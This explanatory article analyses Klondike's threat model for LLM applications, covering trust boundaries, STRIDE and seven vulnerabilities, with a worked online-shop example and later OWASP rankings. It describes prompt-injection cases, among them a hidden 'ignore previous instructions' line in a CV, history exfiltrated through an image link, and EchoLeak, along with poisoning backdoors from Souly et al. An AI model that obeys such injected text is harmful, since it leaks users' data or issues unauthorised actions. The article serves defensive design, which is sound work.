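# Gavin Klondike's "Threat Modeling LLM Applications" and its trust boundaries

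## Drawing the application and its trust boundaries

*Threat Modeling LLM Applications* is a June 2023 blog post by Gavin Klondike, a cybersecurity consultant who writes as GTKlondike. It appeared on the website of AI Village, a community of hackers and data scientists that Sven Cattell founded in 2018. The post examines the security of an imaginary application built around a large language model (LLM), a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). Companies were then connecting LLMs to their own software and customer data, and Klondike meant the post as a starting point for anyone doing so.

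OWASP (2023), a software-security foundation known for its ranking of web-application risks, announced on 23 May that it would draw up a similar Top 10 for LLM applications, and it set the kick-off call for 31 May. Klondike joined, and within about a week he was describing "a bit of debate" among the participants over which behaviours were vulnerabilities and which were features of how LLMs work. He decided to build a threat model to tell them apart. Experts from AI Village gave him input, though he presented the result as his own opinion.

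Klondike started by defining a vulnerability as a weakness in an information system, or in its security procedures, internal controls or implementation, that a threat source could exploit or trigger. This is standard US government wording, which also appears in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency. The definition matters to the debate because it covers the whole system, including its controls, so nobody has to show that the LLM malfunctioned. If a model will repeat anything in its prompt, and the application puts other customers' addresses there, the application has a vulnerability even though the model worked as designed. The definition still requires a lot of judgement, since almost any awkward property of an LLM is a weakness that someone could exploit. Klondike ruled out some topics, such as invented facts, on other grounds.

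### Threat models and prompt injection

A threat model is a structured account of what a system consists of, what could go wrong in it and what to do about that. The modeller usually starts with a data-flow diagram, which shows the main components and has arrows for the data passing between them. According to Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling*, the diagram should have just enough detail to make the system's security properties clear. The modeller draws trust boundaries over the arrows, often as dashed red lines, to separate areas with different levels of trust, such as the public internet and a company's private network. Data that crosses a boundary may need to be checked or blocked, and a request that crosses one often needs proof of who sent it and what that person is allowed to do.

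In *PHANTOM-B*, a white paper on threats to LLM systems, Adam Shostack (2026) says that ordinary data-flow diagrams can represent LLMs without any extension. People forget the trust boundaries, however. Shostack describes a student in one of his courses who called an LLM-generated diagram "pretty good" even though it had no trust boundaries and the class had already discussed why they matter.

Prompt injection, in which text makes a model follow an attacker's instructions, shapes Klondike's diagram more than any other threat. David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gives an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, from December 2025. A recruiter's system sends an LLM a CV with an instruction to score whether it meets the requirements. The candidate has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application.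 The recruiter meant the CV as data, but the model receives the instruction and the CV as a single run of text and predicts the next token from all of it. Security people call this indirect prompt injection because the attacker has no direct access to the system and only writes something it will later process. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types into the chat window.

Shostack calls prompt injection "currently unsolvable", and David C thinks developers may never fully fix it. A diagram of an LLM application therefore has to allow for successful injections.

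### Four parts and three boundaries

Klondike drew a level 0 diagram to keep the exercise general. Level 0 is the coarsest kind of diagram in Microsoft's *Data-flow diagram depth layers*, which says that every system needs one and that it contains only the major parts. Klondike's diagram has four major parts.

External prompt sources include users, website content and the bodies of emails. Users belong in the same box as web pages because both supply text that ends up in the prompt, and an attacker can write the text in either case.

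The next part is the LLM itself. Klondike's examples are GPT-4, LLaMA and Claude. On its own, an LLM only turns text into more text. To look something up or change anything in the world, it depends on server-side functions, which are code that the application runs based on the model's output. Other writers call these functions tools or plugins. Typically, the developer describes the available functions in the prompt, the model outputs a function's name and the values to pass to it, the application runs the code, and the result goes back into the prompt. Klondike's example of server-side functions is the set of tools in LangChain, a programming library for connecting LLMs to other software.

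The last part is private data sources, which include internal documents and vector databases. A vector database stores passages of text as numbers so that an application can find the ones closest in meaning to a question.

The model sits in the middle, and a trust boundary separates it from each of the other parts:

- TB01 lies between the model and the external sources. Questions, web pages and emails cross it on the way in, and the model's answers cross it on the way out.
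- TB02 lies between the model and the server-side functions. Requests to run a function go out from the model, and the functions' results come back.
- TB03 lies between the model and the private data. Queries go out, and documents or records come back.

Klondike described the usual design in August 2023 in *Steve Wilson and Gavin Klondike -- OWASP Top Ten for LLM Release*, an episode of The Application Security Podcast. It has only one trust boundary, with the user on one side and the LLM and all the internal functions and information on the other. A user who can steer the model then has a way to reach everything on the other side. Klondike proposed treating the model as another user, much like a personal assistant. One person's assistant should not have access to another person's information, and the same applies to an LLM working for one person. This is why Klondike writes in the post that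 developers "MUST" consider TB02 and TB03.

LangChain shows what can happen without TB02. Klondike said on the podcast that the library passed the model's output directly to a Python interpreter, so anyone who could talk to the model could have it write Python that ran commands on the server's operating system. He said people discussed the root cause at length. He attributed the problem to the missing boundary, because the code trusted the model's output even though an outsider could have dictated all of it.

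### Why TB01 runs both ways

For comparison, when a customer types a name into an ordinary web form, the programmer treats it as untrusted. A standard technique, the parameterised query, passes the name to the database so that, as David C explains, the database engine can never interpret it as an instruction. The programmer also designs the page that comes back, with the customer's name in a known place. If the programmer has done the job properly, an attacker controls only what goes into the form.

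An LLM's whole reply depends on the whole prompt, so anyone who controls part of the input can influence any part of the output. Klondike concluded that developers should distrust the model's output as well as its input, which makes TB01 a two-way boundary. His example is cross-site scripting (XSS), an attack in which a malicious script runs in someone's browser. An attacker gets the model to return a script outside the code block that would have displayed it as harmless text, and the browser executes it.

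A user who does this in a private chat mostly attacks himself. The argument is stronger when the input comes from a third party, as in another case Klondike described on the podcast. Someone asks a chatbot to summarise a web page. Hidden text on the page instructs the model to include an image in its answer and to put the conversation history into the image's web address. When the browser tries to load the image, it sends that address, including the conversation history, to the attacker's server. The attack crosses TB01 once in each direction. A filter that examined only the user's message would have found nothing, because that message was harmless.

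Klondike's post calls LLMs "unique" in needing distrust on both sides, which goes a little too far. Web developers have long had to encode what their sites send back, because an attacker's script can be stored in a database until the site displays it to somebody else. Klondike drew this parallel on the podcast. The difference is one of degree, but it is large, because a web programmer knows which parts of a page came from strangers, whereas any sentence in an LLM's answer might have.

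The same reasoning applies to the inner boundaries. Brauchler (2025), in *When Guardrails Aren't Enough*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, gave the rule that a model can be trusted no more than the least trustworthy text in its prompt. David C endorses a version from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, in which a model's privileges drop to the level of any party whose text it processes. If the prompt contains a stranger's email, a request that arrives at TB02 deserves no more trust than a request from the stranger.

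Taint analysis, a common way to trace untrusted input through a program to the places where it could do harm, does not help much here. According to *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (2026), even mature taint analysis tools, including CodeQL and Semgrep, cannot trace input through an LLM call and do not flag the model's output as untrusted. A developer who relies on them therefore gets no warning when a stranger's text goes in at TB01 and comes out as a command at TB02.

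### The eight assumptions

Every threat model rests on assumptions, and Microsoft advises teams to check each one and consider what happens if it is wrong. Klondike listed eight, which together determine what problems the exercise can find.

Klondike assumed that the surrounding application already follows OWASP's older Top 10 for web applications, so his threat model leaves out traditional flaws and covers only what the LLM adds. He also excluded denial of service, meaning attempts to overload a system until legitimate users cannot reach it.

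Other assumptions make the imaginary application more exposed. It has no content filters between the model and the functions or data sources, an omission that Klondike said was common in recent LLM applications. The model's output therefore reaches TB02 and TB03 unaltered, so the exercise shows the worst that can happen there. Klondike also counts unfettered access to the LLM's programming interface as a threat, because people were already seeing it in practice. An attacker who sends requests straight to that interface can bypass any limits that exist only in the chat page.

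The remaining assumptions about data concern what the model might reveal. The model is private or fine-tuned, meaning that someone has trained it further for a particular purpose, as is common in custom applications. The operator therefore has some control over the training data and needs to find out what it contained. The operator also stores conversations to debug the application and improve future models. Klondike kept user privacy in mind because a customer's messages may stay in a log for months or become training data for the next version.

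The two assumptions that most affect the result concern access and origin. On access, Klondike assumed that the application properly controls who may use the LLM but enforces nothing between the LLM and the other internal components. This describes how people were building these applications, and Klondike recommends against building them that way. Because TB02 and TB03 start with no controls, the exercise recommends a control there only if it stops a particular threat. A team whose functions already check permissions should change this assumption before copying the results, or it will list problems that it has already solved.

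Klondike classifies text by who could have written it, regardless of how it reached the application. He assumes that prompts from server-side functions come only from internal channels, and he treats content as external when the application looks up a website or parses an email. A function that downloads a web page is internal code behind TB02, but the page's content is still external. Indirect prompt injection therefore belongs to TB01, even when a function fetched the text.

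The rule is sound, but it makes the diagram harder to apply to a real system, where a single function may return the company's own figures in one field and an outsider's text in another. Someone who traces the data through the code will see all of it arriving from behind TB02. To use Klondike's diagram correctly, they have to identify who wrote each piece of text and draw an external source behind any function that fetches outsiders' text.

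### An example: a shop's support assistant

For example, the diagram could show a hypothetical online shop's support assistant, which runs on an LLM. Customers sign in and type questions into a chat window, and the assistant also drafts replies to emails sent to the support address. It can call one function to look up orders and another to issue refunds. Behind these functions is a database of 40,000 customer records with names, addresses and past orders.

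| Part of the shop | Place in the diagram | Boundary | Toward the model | Away from the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers in the chat window | External prompt source | TB01 | Questions and complaints | Answers |
| Emails to the support address | External prompt source | TB01 | Text that anyone may have written | Draft replies |
| Order-lookup function | Server-side function | TB02 | Order status | An order number |
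| Refund function | Server-side function | TB02 | Confirmation or refusal | An order number and an amount |
| 40,000 customer records | Private data source | TB03 | Names, addresses, past orders | A query |

The order-lookup function gets its answers from the customer database, but Klondike describes TB03 as lying between the model and the data and mentions no function in between. Counting a lookup at both boundaries is safest, because the shop has to decide at TB02 whether the model may call the function at all, and at TB03 whose record the function may return.

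The shop's database, behind TB03, also contains text written by outsiders. Each order includes a delivery note that the customer typed at checkout, such as a request to leave the parcel with a neighbour. Klondike mentions only websites and emails when he explains his rule about origin, but the reason for the rule applies equally to delivery notes, so the shop should treat them as external text.

Suppose a customer signs in, gives an order number and asks where her parcel is. Her question crosses TB01. The model outputs a request to run the lookup function with that number, and the request crosses TB02. The function fetches the record, the record enters the prompt, and the model's answer goes back across TB01 to her browser. The shop identified her when she signed in, but under Klondike's assumption about access, nothing after that point uses her identity. The lookup function will return any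 order, so if she types her neighbour's order number, she gets her neighbour's record. The refund function will also pay out on any order.

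## Listing the threats and choosing controls

With the diagram and assumptions settled, Klondike went through each boundary looking for threats, usually the most time-consuming part of the exercise. He used STRIDE, a checklist of six threat types whose initials spell the name. Microsoft teaches it to its own engineers, having found that people who had to brainstorm threats from a diagram did much better with some structure. Each threat type undermines one property of a secure system, as Microsoft's *Threat modeling framework* sets out:

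| Threat | What the attacker does | Property at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretends to be someone or something else | Authentication: users are who they claim to be |
| Tampering | Changes data without permission | Integrity: nobody has maliciously altered the data |
| Repudiation | Denies having done something | Non-repudiation: records tie each action to a user |
| Information disclosure | Sees data without permission | Confidentiality: data stays with those entitled to it |
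| Denial of service | Overwhelms the system | Availability: the system keeps handling requests |
| Elevation of privilege | Gains permissions they should not have | Authorisation: users can do only what they are allowed to do |

The last column points to the remedy. Someone who finds a spoofing threat, for example, would look at how the system checks identity. But the categories overlap a lot. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE* describes an attacker who elevates his privileges and then uses them to tamper with data. Prompt injection is especially hard to place. Sophos' *Unravelling the attack surface of AI systems*, which applies STRIDE to AI, lists it under both spoofing and tampering and connects it with information disclosure. All three can be right, depending on what the attacker does with the injection. A team gains little by arguing over the category as long as it records the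 threat.

### Two tables for each boundary

Klondike normally fills in three tables for each trust boundary, one for the element on each side and one for the channel between them. He left out the channel table here because this threat model is only high-level. Each table has a row for every STRIDE category and columns for strengths and weaknesses. A strength is anything that would prevent a vulnerability in that category. He published the completed tables as images and listed the resulting vulnerabilities in text, without assigning them to categories.

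The online shop's refund function shows why each element needs its own table. In the spoofing row, the shop could list the customer's sign-in as a strength for the chat window, but it would have to list a weakness for the refund function, which doesn't receive the customer's identity. Under repudiation, the log may record the assistant as the source of every refund, so the shop cannot tell who caused a suspicious one. Under elevation of privilege, a customer who steers the model can get refunds on other people's orders.

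Klondike's tables produced seven vulnerabilities, VULN01 to VULN07, and he gave each a recommendation with the same number, REC01 to REC07.

### TB01: users, web pages and emails

VULN01 is prompt injection, which Klondike describes as users modifying the system prompt. The system prompt contains the developer's standing instructions, and the application usually puts it before the user's text. An attacker adds text that leads the model to act against these instructions, and rarely edits them directly.

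Shostack gives the example of an LLM that processes expense claims. An employee adds a story to a claim about a grandmother who found it better to approve the occasional out-of-policy expense than to argue about it. If nothing else checks it, Shostack expects a claim for a stay at the Ritz to "sail on through".

In REC01, Klondike admits that there is "not a lot we can do directly" and recommends limiting the consequences instead. The developer should keep confidential data out of the model's training, treat all its output as untrusted, and restrict the data and actions it can request.

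Models have become much harder to manipulate since 2023. *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, an article by 鲍 on a Chinese financial news site, reports that GPT-6 Sol scored 97.13% on OpenAI's tests of indirect prompt injection in October 2026. If 2.87% of attacks succeed, an attacker who can keep trying at the same odds needs about 35 attempts on average. The real odds could be better or worse for the attacker, since OpenAI tested the model with its own automated attack method. But 35 emails cost almost nothing to send, so REC01 still makes sense.

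VULN02 concerns the settings that accompany a prompt, such as the temperature (how random the choice of tokens is), the length of the answer and the choice of model. If the browser sends these settings with each question and the server passes them on unchecked, a user can edit them to run up the company's bill with very long answers, or to switch to an older model that is easier to manipulate.

REC02 is to expose as little of the programming interface as possible to outsiders and to filter what they send. The simplest way to do this is for the server to choose the settings and ignore any sent by the browser. Klondike includes web pages and emails among the outside sources here, but their text normally ends up only in the prompt, where it cannot change the settings, so the main threat comes from people who can send requests themselves.

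VULN03 may occur without an attacker when users type trade secrets, medical details that US law protects, or other private information into a third party's site. The information may then stay in the operator's logs, and if another company runs the model, that company receives it too.

REC03 is to warn users when they sign up and each time they connect to the LLM. This is probably the weakest of the seven recommendations, because people soon stop reading a notice they see every day. The shop's code could also remove anything that looks like a card number before saving a message.

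VULN04 is that the model cannot withhold what it has been given. Klondike puts it strongly: "Anything presented to an LLM can be retrieved by a user." Suppose the shop's system prompt contains a staff discount code and an instruction never to reveal it. The model still predicts every answer from text that includes the code. A customer can ask for the code in a poem, in French or one letter at a time, and only one of these requests has to work.

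Training data can also leak, though less predictably, since a model does not reproduce everything it was trained on. Sophos distinguishes data extraction, in which an attacker reconstructs sensitive information from the model's answers, from membership inference, in which the attacker learns only whether a particular item was in the training data. Even that can be damaging if the data came from a clinic's patients, for example.

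Under REC04, developers should therefore not train the model on anything that some of its users aren't allowed to see. They should also put access controls on the data sources rather than rely on the model to decide who may see what.

### TB02: functions that act on the model's output

VULN05 is output controlled by the prompt, the same weakness that makes TB01 a two-way boundary. At TB02, the application may act on that output. OWASP named much the same problem insecure output handling. Its *LLM02* entry defines this as insufficient checking, cleaning and handling of a model's output before it goes to other components, and compares it to giving users indirect access to additional functions.

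The damage depends on what the next component does with the text:

- In unintended code execution, the component runs the text as a program. Klondike's example is `exec()`, a command that does exactly this, and LangChain's use of a Python interpreter had the same effect.
- In cross-site scripting, the component is a browser. It treats a script in the model's answer as part of the shop's own page, so the script may be able to read what the customer sees or send requests in her name.
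- A database can run a harmful query. In one of OWASP's scenarios, a model turns chat messages into database queries, and a user asks it for one that deletes every table.

REC05 is to treat all output as untrusted and restrict it before any function uses it. The right restriction depends on where the output goes. For web pages, OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* recommends encoding, which makes the browser display a script as harmless text. For databases, it recommends parameterised queries.

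Parameterised queries work well when the programmer writes the query and the model only fills in a value, such as an order number. They do not help if the model writes the whole query, because an attacker who manipulates the model then controls the query itself. An application that works this way needs a database account with no permission to delete anything.

Klondike also recommends checks on both sides of TB02, as a website should check a form both in the browser and on the server. The application can reject a malformed request before sending it, but the function should make its own check in case a request reaches it by another route.

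VULN06 is harder to follow because its title describes function results going straight back into the model, while its explanation describes unrestricted requests going out to functions. Such requests can disclose sensitive information or cause server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which an attacker gets a company's server to send a request that he could not send himself.

Suppose the shop gives its assistant a third function, which fetches web pages. An attacker asks for a summary of a page that exists only on the shop's internal network, such as the page where staff manage accounts. The shop's server can reach that page even though the attacker's computer cannot, so the function fetches it, the text enters the prompt, and the assistant summarises it. The attack needs both an unrestricted request and an unfiltered result, which may be why Klondike treated them as one vulnerability.

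REC06 covers only what functions return, which developers should filter to remove sensitive information before it goes to a user or into future training data. In the example, a filter might keep the staff page from the attacker, but the server would still have sent the request, and some requests, such as one that resets an account, do harm by themselves. The shop therefore also has to check the address before fetching anything. REC05 covers this check because the address is part of the model's output. Comparing the address with a short list of permitted sites would be enough.

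### TB03: private data

VULN05 appears again at TB03, because a request for data is also model output. The new problem is VULN07, unrestricted access to sensitive information. Klondike writes that LLMs "have no concept of authorization or confidentiality", so if a model can reach a whole database, its users can too.

*Analyzing AI Application Threat Models*, from the security consultancy NCC Group, describes a similar case. A model that compares financial records can read several users' data at once, although the interface customers normally use would block this. An attacker who cannot get past the interface may be able to get the data through the model.

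VULN04 and VULN07 are easy to confuse. VULN04 concerns information already in the prompt or the training data, while VULN07 concerns information the model can still request. Fixing VULN07 makes VULN04 less serious because it reduces the amount of sensitive information that enters the prompt.

REC07 is to treat access from the LLM "as though it were a typical user" and to check identity and permissions before releasing any data. A developer could easily misread this and give the assistant its own account with access to every record, because the assistant serves every customer. That account would pass every permission check, so the data would be no better protected than before.

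The assistant should have the permissions of the customer it is serving. The customer's identity must come from her sign-in, because if the model supplies the customer number, anyone who controls the prompt can choose a different one.

### Why the controls belong outside the model

None of the seven recommendations depends on the model refusing a request. REC03 is aimed at users, REC01 and REC04 partly concern training data, and the rest applies to the code around the model.

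David C gives the fullest argument for this approach. Researchers have tried to detect injections, train models to put the developer's instructions first, and mark which parts of a prompt are data. He thinks these methods can make attacks harder, but that they all impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none. He is especially wary of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

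He compares an LLM to a "confused deputy", a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls LLMs "inherently confusable" and recommends deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary code that applies the same rule however persuasive the prompt is. Shostack likewise blames successful injections on missing controls, especially where designers rely on the LLM to judge whether its own input is safe.

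A team can therefore estimate the possible harm by assuming that an injection has succeeded and asking what the attacker could do if he called the functions himself. According to David C, that is the worst an injection can do once a system acts on an LLM's output. He says that if the organisation could not tolerate that harm even after adding safeguards, it may have picked a bad use for an LLM.

### The shop's possible losses

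Suppose a signed-in customer has placed three orders with the shop, for £20, £35 and £65. At first, the assistant's database account can read all 40,000 customer records, and the refund function accepts any order number and any amount.

An attacker with this customer's account could therefore read all 40,000 records by asking about one order number after another. They could also have the model request a £5,000 refund on the £20 order.

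The shop starts with REC07. Its code takes the customer's identity from her sign-in and adds it to every database query, so the lookup function finds an order only if it belongs to her. The attacker can now reach only one of the 40,000 customer records, which contains three orders. If the attacker is the customer herself, she learns nothing new.

After this change, the refund function still pays out any refund the model submits, so the shop follows REC05 and adds a check to that function. The order must belong to the signed-in customer, and the refunds on it may not add up to more than she paid. She can now get at most £120, the total price of her three orders.

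The shop then caps automatic refunds at £30 per customer per month and sends anything larger to an employee. This also comes under REC05. The code has to count earlier refunds, because a £30 limit on each request would still let her collect the full £120 in a few instalments.

| Controls in place | Records within reach | Most the customer can get in automatic refunds | Source of the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
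| None | 40,000 | No fixed limit | |
| Lookups limited to the signed-in customer | 1, with 3 orders | No fixed limit | REC07 |
| Refunds also limited to her orders and the price paid | 1, with 3 orders | £120 | REC05 |
| Refunds also capped at £30 a month | 1, with 3 orders | £30 a month | REC05 |

Suppose she now writes that she is the shop's manager testing the refund system, and this injection gets the model to request a refund for the £65 order. The function confirms that the order is hers and that she paid £65, but the amount is over the £30 limit, so the request goes to an employee. If the shop had put the limit only in the system prompt, the same message could have got her the money.

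The figures in the table also depend on other recommendations. If the shop had fine-tuned its model on the customer records, contrary to REC01 and REC04, the model might reproduce some of them without querying the database. REC06 reduces what can leak from the one remaining record. A customer asking about a parcel needs only its status, so the lookup function can remove her name and address before the result enters the prompt. An injection hidden in text from someone else could then expose less of her data.

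Emails need a stricter limit because their senders have not signed in and can forge the sender's address. David C endorses the rule that an assistant reading a stranger's email should have only a stranger's privileges. The shop's assistant therefore cannot look up customer records or issue refunds when it reads these emails. It can still draft a general reply, and an employee can add the order details.

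The £30 cap applies to each customer, so it does not limit the total loss if a successful trick spreads online. If all 40,000 customers used it in the same month, the shop would lose up to £1.2 million. A daily limit on the shop's total automatic refunds, also enforced in code, would reduce that to an amount the shop can afford. The shop should also log the requests that its functions reject. David C points out that attackers usually have to refine an attack, so a run of rejected requests may reveal one before it succeeds.

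## What the model leaves out and where it misleads

The shop's controls address only the threats on Klondike's list, and he left some well-known problems off it. Klondike argued that hallucinations, or invented answers, are part of how LLMs work and that security people should plan around them. He left out poisoned training data because he wanted to see a real case first. He also set aside denial of service "for this exercise" without giving a reason.

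All three now appear in OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications, whose third edition came out in August 2026. Respan (2026), a company that sells testing tools for AI agents, traced the entries through the earlier editions. The table adds Klondike's treatment of each:

| OWASP's 2026 name | Rank in 2023 | Rank in 2025 | Rank in 2026 | Klondike's treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | 1 | VULN01 |
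| Data and model poisoning | 3 | 4 | 5 | Excluded |
| Unbounded consumption (in 2023, model denial of service) | 4 | 10 | 6 | Excluded |
| Misinformation (in 2023, overreliance) | 9 | 9 | 7 | Excluded |
| Improper output handling (in 2023, insecure output handling) | 2 | 5 | 10 | VULN05 |

Because of how OWASP produces its ranks, we can't conclude from them that Klondike kept a minor risk and threw out three bigger ones.

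### How OWASP ranked the risks

OWASP based earlier editions of its list on practitioners' judgement alone, but the new edition also uses records of real incidents (OWASP, 2026). Steve Wilson, who founded the list, told ReversingLabs, a software-security company, that the project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Classifiers then sorted the 6,639 that had enough detail. Practitioners' votes count for three quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter. The project leaders didn't want one noisy year of data to outweigh the votes, but a quarter is enough to move an entry when the votes and the incidents differ widely.

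Prompt injection came first in the expert vote but twelfth in the incidents, according to RockCyber's *Two witnesses disagree about prompt injection* (2026). RockCyber's founder, Rock Lambros, is one of the list's two leads. The post puts the expert side at roughly 29 practitioners, far fewer than the "hundreds" who contributed to the document. It reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.20 between the vote and the incidents, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The 90% confidence interval runs from -0.16 to 0.57, so the true agreement could be moderate or no better than chance.

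The project leaders attribute the low count for prompt injection to a "defense effect", meaning that teams fight it so hard that few clean exploits reach a public database. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) goes further, taking the low count as a sign that defences are working. The count alone can't show that, since a rare or badly recorded attack would also leave few records. RockCyber's explanation is more convincing. Many of the records are CVEs, entries in a public catalogue of software flaws, and a CVE normally describes one flaw in particular versions of one product. Prompt injection often has no faulty version and no patch, so it doesn't fit this format well.

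The ranking is therefore useful for reminding a team of risks it has forgotten. It doesn't show how likely a risk is or how much it would cost the shop, and a fall in rank doesn't mean that a risk has shrunk. Improper output handling fell to tenth even though OWASP widened the entry. Advait Patel, who created a security tool for OWASP, told ReversingLabs that it fell "because everything above it got more urgent". Some of Klondike's concerns at TB02 also now come under the third-ranked entry, excessive agency, which means giving a model more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs.

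### Invented answers

Klondike compared an LLM to the predictive text on a phone. He called made-up output "not a bug, it's a feature" because both systems produce a likely next word, whether or not the result is true.

This is right about the model, but the same reasoning would also exclude prompt injection as a vulnerability. Prompt injection follows from predicting the next token from everything in the prompt, and Klondike put it first on his list. An application that acts on an invented answer without checking it also seems to meet his definition of a vulnerability.

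A better reason for the exclusion is that these failures often have no attacker. Practitioners ranked misinformation near the bottom in the 2026 vote, but it ranked near the top in the incident data, the widest gap on the list. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, by the security company Mend.io, concludes that the most expensive failures have no attacker. Incident counts can't establish what the incidents cost, but they do suggest that a team whose threat model covers only attackers needs to deal with invented answers elsewhere.

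The shop's refund checks would miss an error the assistant made up itself. Suppose a customer asks about her £20 order, and the assistant falsely states that the courier lost it and requests a refund. The order is hers, she paid £20 and she is under the £30 monthly cap, so the function issues the refund. The cap limits the loss, but only a comparison with the courier's tracking record would catch the mistake.

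### Denial of service and the bill

Leaving out denial of service made some sense in 2023, because websites already had ways to handle floods of traffic. But LLM applications can become overloaded without a flood. Eilon Cohen, head of security research at Pillar Security, told ReversingLabs that one request can lead to "dozens or hundreds of operations behind the scenes", as the model reasons at length, calls functions and retries the ones that fail.

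Suppose the shop allows each customer 20 messages a minute, and an awkward question makes the assistant call the model 50 times at 2p a call. A customer who sends 20 such questions a minute can cost the shop £20 a minute, or £1,200 an hour, without exceeding the message limit. VULN02 covers only part of this, because the customer hasn't changed any settings. The shop also needs to limit the number of calls per message and each customer's daily spending on calls.

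The incident evidence is weaker for unbounded consumption than for misinformation. Mend.io attributes its rise from tenth to sixth to the practitioners' vote. But the controls take little effort, and STRIDE already has a row for denial of service, so a team copying Klondike's exercise should fill it in.

### Poisoned training data

An attacker poisons training data by planting documents that change how the model later behaves. Klondike assumed that his application's LLM was already complete, so any poisoning would have happened before his diagram starts. He thought an attacker would need either a developer's access to the training data or developers who accepted data directly from untrusted sources, as with Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to post abuse in 2016. He wanted "a recent CVE or real-world example" from outside academia before putting poisoning on the list.

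The strongest later evidence comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control some percentage of the training data, which would be an impractical amount of text for a large model. The researchers tested this by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which consisted of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens. The aim was to create a backdoor that made the model write gibberish after the trigger but behave normally otherwise.

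The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict. Text was noticeably degraded at a rise of 50, and the trigger caused rises of more than 200.

Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. In another experiment, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, but further training on clean data slowly weakened this backdoor.

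This doesn't meet Klondike's bar, because the researchers poisoned their own models and assumed that an attacker could get the documents into the training data. Other candidates fall short too. OWASP's *LLM04:2025 データおよびモデルポイズニング (Data and Model Poisoning)*, a Japanese translation of the 2025 entry, refers to Tay, which Klondike had already considered and which was seven years old when he wrote. It also refers to PoisonGPT, a demonstration in which the company Mithril Security put an altered model on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Vectra AI's *Data poisoning* describes a simulation, published in *Nature Medicine*, in which replacing 0.001% of training tokens with medical misinformation made models more likely to repeat medical errors.

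Klondike presented accepting untrusted data as something that would have to go wrong, but developers routinely train LLMs on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. He also assumed that the operator stores conversations to improve future models. If the shop does this, its customers are writing its training data, and one determined customer could hold 250 conversations. Nobody has shown that such an attack would work through a shop's chat logs, and it would depend on which conversations the shop selected. Limiting how many of each customer's conversations go into the training set would still be a sensible precaution.

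OWASP's 2026 list ranks poisoning fifth, but that doesn't show whether Klondike was right to exclude training, because the entry covers much more than Klondike excluded. According to Respan, it also covers data that an application retrieves while running. An attacker can plant text in that data long after training has finished, so this kind of poisoning belongs in Klondike's diagram even if training does not.

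### An outsider's email in a company mailbox

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions using their organisation's emails and documents. In 2025 Aim Security found a flaw in it called EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), an outsider sent an email containing instructions. Copilot followed them, retrieved other internal data and put it into a request that the outsider could observe.

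Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Both records describe it as usable without an account or any action by the victim. The attack was a controlled demonstration. Microsoft fixed the service and reported no known exploitation against customers.

EchoLeak exposes a weakness in Klondike's diagram. An outsider's email in a company mailbox fits two of its boxes, external prompt sources and private data. By Klondike's rule about origin, the email is external, but a reader following the arrows will see it arrive from the mailbox, across TB03. It then passes REC07's permission check because it is addressed to the employee, and REC07 does not cover data that contains instructions.

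A team therefore has to label the email as an outsider's text and keep the label on every copy the application makes. Vector databases make the label easy to lose, because they store short passages cut from longer documents. Without a label, a passage from a stranger's email can look like one from the staff handbook. Some documents also contain text from several sources. If an employee's report quotes a customer's complaint, the safe choice is to treat the whole report as no more trustworthy than the complaint.

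### Acting with the victim's permissions

REC07 works well when the attacker is the person using the assistant, such as the customer who asks for her neighbour's order. In EchoLeak, however, an outsider's instructions exploited Copilot's access to data that the employee could legitimately read, so the attack didn't need to exceed the employee's permissions.

The shop could have the same problem with its delivery notes. Suppose a manager, who is allowed to read all 40,000 customer records, asks the assistant to summarise the day's notes, and one customer's note contains an instruction to look up other people's addresses. The lookup function checks the manager's permissions and returns the addresses, because the attacker's instruction now runs with the manager's access. If the assistant had read the note while serving the customer who wrote it, the same check would have limited the instruction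 to her own record.

RockCyber recommends "permissions scoped to the task rather than to the identity". To summarize the day's delivery notes, the assistant needs only those notes, so the shop can switch off the lookup function during that task. Limiting permissions this way is harder for an assistant like Copilot, because people use it to compare outsiders' emails with internal documents. The stricter rule, which gives an assistant reading a stranger's email only a stranger's privileges, would make that comparison impossible.

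### Checking what leaves

An attacker who gets the assistant to collect data still needs a way to receive it. If the data leaves in the assistant's answer, the application can stop it at the outward half of TB01 by removing images and links to unknown sites before the answer reaches the browser. *Trust No AI* (2024) reports that Amazon fixed a leak in its assistant Q for Business by not displaying links.

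The application has to check where the browser might send the data as well as who may read it. Klondike's recommendations don't lead directly to this check. REC05 concerns output that other functions will use, and REC06's filter doesn't help when the user is entitled to see the information. OWASP's 2026 entry on improper output handling now includes this, according to Invicti, which mentions programs that automatically fetch outside resources named in a model's output.

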